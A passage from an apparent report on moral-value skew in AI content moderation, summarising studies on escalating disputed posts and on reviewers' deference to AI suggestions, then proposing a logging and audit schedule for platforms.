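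In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) looked for disputed posts by having one model judge each post from five perspectives: preventing harm, considering context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression and applying the law. They measured how similar the five written justifications were. They reasoned that similar justifications with different verdicts point to a conflict of values, whereas different justifications may mean only that the post is unclear.

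They tested this on 1,000 posts from a hate-speech collection, using a scale of human disagreement from 0 to 1. The five verdicts counted as agreement if at least four matched.

| Justifications | Verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |

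Sending every split verdict to a person would mean reviewing 762 of the 1,000 posts. Reviewing only the 127 posts in the first row would be more manageable, and those posts had the highest human disagreement. In the same kind of paired comparison, the full method picked out highly disputed posts 72 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for counting split votes and 61 percent for one model's stated confidence. The full method's advantage disappeared when all five prompts were identical.

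In one political post, the writer complained that "these people" were "destroying everything we built". The perspectives on harm and community norms favoured removal, while those on free expression and law favoured keeping the post. All of them took the degrading language and political setting into account but weighed them differently. Wawer and Chudziak caution that human disagreement can also come from missing context, and that the reasons a model writes may not be the actual basis for its decision. They did not test the method with professional moderators.

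When the concern is moral value skew, it is worth spending some of the reviewers' time on disputed posts even if the cost formula assigns that time elsewhere, because annotators' values are most likely to decide the verdict on those posts. The choice of posts for review can also be skewed. Suppose a platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.95 and sends those between 0.80 and 0.95 to reviewers, who restore most of the harmless ones. If liberty wording adds 0.10 to a post's score, reviewers will probably restore a harmless post in care wording that scores 0.87, but the same post in liberty wording scores 0.97 and is removed without anyone reading it.

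### Reviewers who see an AI suggestion

Reviewers correct a model's skew only if they judge independently of the model and do not share the skew. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, studied both conditions in a different kind of moderation. They asked 50 people to read 70 disputes each between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site, and say which side seemed more reasonable. Half also saw a suggestion labelled as coming from AI.

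The researchers made small changes to real disputes, such as adding a reference to platform rules, a threat or an offer of compensation. Without suggestions, five of the ten kinds of change moved judgments towards the business. Mentioning platform rules had this effect whichever side did it. Some participants thought a business's threat sounded official and a customer's sounded emotional.

With suggestions, four of the five biases became weaker, including those for threats and compensation. But the effect of mentioning rules grew, and a new bias appeared in favour of whichever side included a link, even though the link led nowhere. One participant assumed that the AI had checked the link. Reasons that criticised one side's case also influenced judgments more than reasons that supported the other side.

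Li, Tu and colleagues wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves, basing them on the verdicts and best arguments of Dianping's volunteer reviewers to keep the quality high. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to good advice labelled as AI, but not how often they would follow bad advice. The researchers cite earlier work on that question, including research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithms and thought less critically, and research in which people accepted suggestions that fitted their expectations and rejected the rest.

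Because the study tested ten kinds of change, some effects could also have appeared by chance. In the group without suggestions, only the effects for threats and compensation would clearly survive a strict correction for ten tests. The study concerned the power of the people in a dispute, not the moral appeal of a post, but it suggests testing whether moderation reviewers give more credit to a post that invokes rules or respected institutions.

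A platform can measure how much its reviewers defer to the model by hiding the model's verdict in a random share of cases. Suppose they uphold 90 percent of flags on liberty posts when they can see the verdict and 70 percent when they can't. If seeing the verdict raises the rate by those 20 points for liberty posts but by only 5 points for care posts, review is preserving a skew that independent judgment would reduce. The next model could also learn this skew if the company trains it on these reviewers' decisions, because the training data would include the old model's errors as human labels.

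Reviewers' own values shape their labels, just as annotators' values do, even when the model's verdict is hidden from them. Sending disputed posts to several reviewers with different moral outlooks would help, and the platform could combine their judgments using the methods applied to training labels, such as juries or soft labels.

### A monitoring routine

A single audit goes out of date when the policy, the model or the news changes. The triggers in the proposed schedule below are starting points that a platform should adjust to its size. Every figure is broken down by the six moral concerns, with posts that make no moral appeal as a baseline.

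| What to log | How often | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate and median score | Daily | One concern's flag rate moves by a fifth from its four-week average while the others stay steady |
| Shares of flagged posts removed automatically, reviewed and restored | Weekly | One concern has a clearly higher share of automatic removals, or of restored posts, for four weeks |
| False-positive and false-negative rates on posts that people have labelled | Monthly | The same gap between two concerns is statistically significant two months in a row |
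| Verdicts and scores on matched pairs | Before any change to the model, policy, prompt or threshold, and monthly | One version of the pairs gets significantly more flags, or the score gap widens after a change |
| Reviewers' decisions with and without the model's verdict | Quarterly | Seeing the verdict changes decisions much more for one concern than for others |

The daily and weekly figures can use a model's moral labels because they serve only as warnings. A jump in flags on authority posts, for example, may reflect a heated argument about the police. For the monthly figures, people need to check both the moral appeal and the violation. At the sample size given earlier for a gap between 5 and 8 percent, the six concerns together require about 6,360 harmless posts, which a small platform could collect over a quarter. The sample has to include posts that the model did not flag, or it will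 miss the false negatives.

Requiring a gap to appear two months in a row before starting a review prevents most false alarms. Checking the 15 comparisons between concerns every month makes 180 comparisons a year, and at the usual 5 percent level, about nine would look significant by chance. If each month's sample is new, the same comparison should look significant by chance in the same direction two months in a row only about once in five years. A very large gap should start a review immediately.

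Matched pairs are easy to rerun, and they can reveal unannounced vendor changes to a hosted model. The platform should replace some of them regularly, since a fixed set stops resembling current arguments. Appeals are also a useful warning, but they cover only users who complain.

Each log entry should record the model version, the exact policy and prompt, and the threshold. When a trigger fires, the team can first have people check a sample of the moral labels, then rerun the same posts, restoring one earlier setting at a time. If the gap disappears when the old policy is restored, the new wording is the likely cause. If the gap remains under every earlier setting, the team should look at the posts, because the topic or tone of the debate may have changed.
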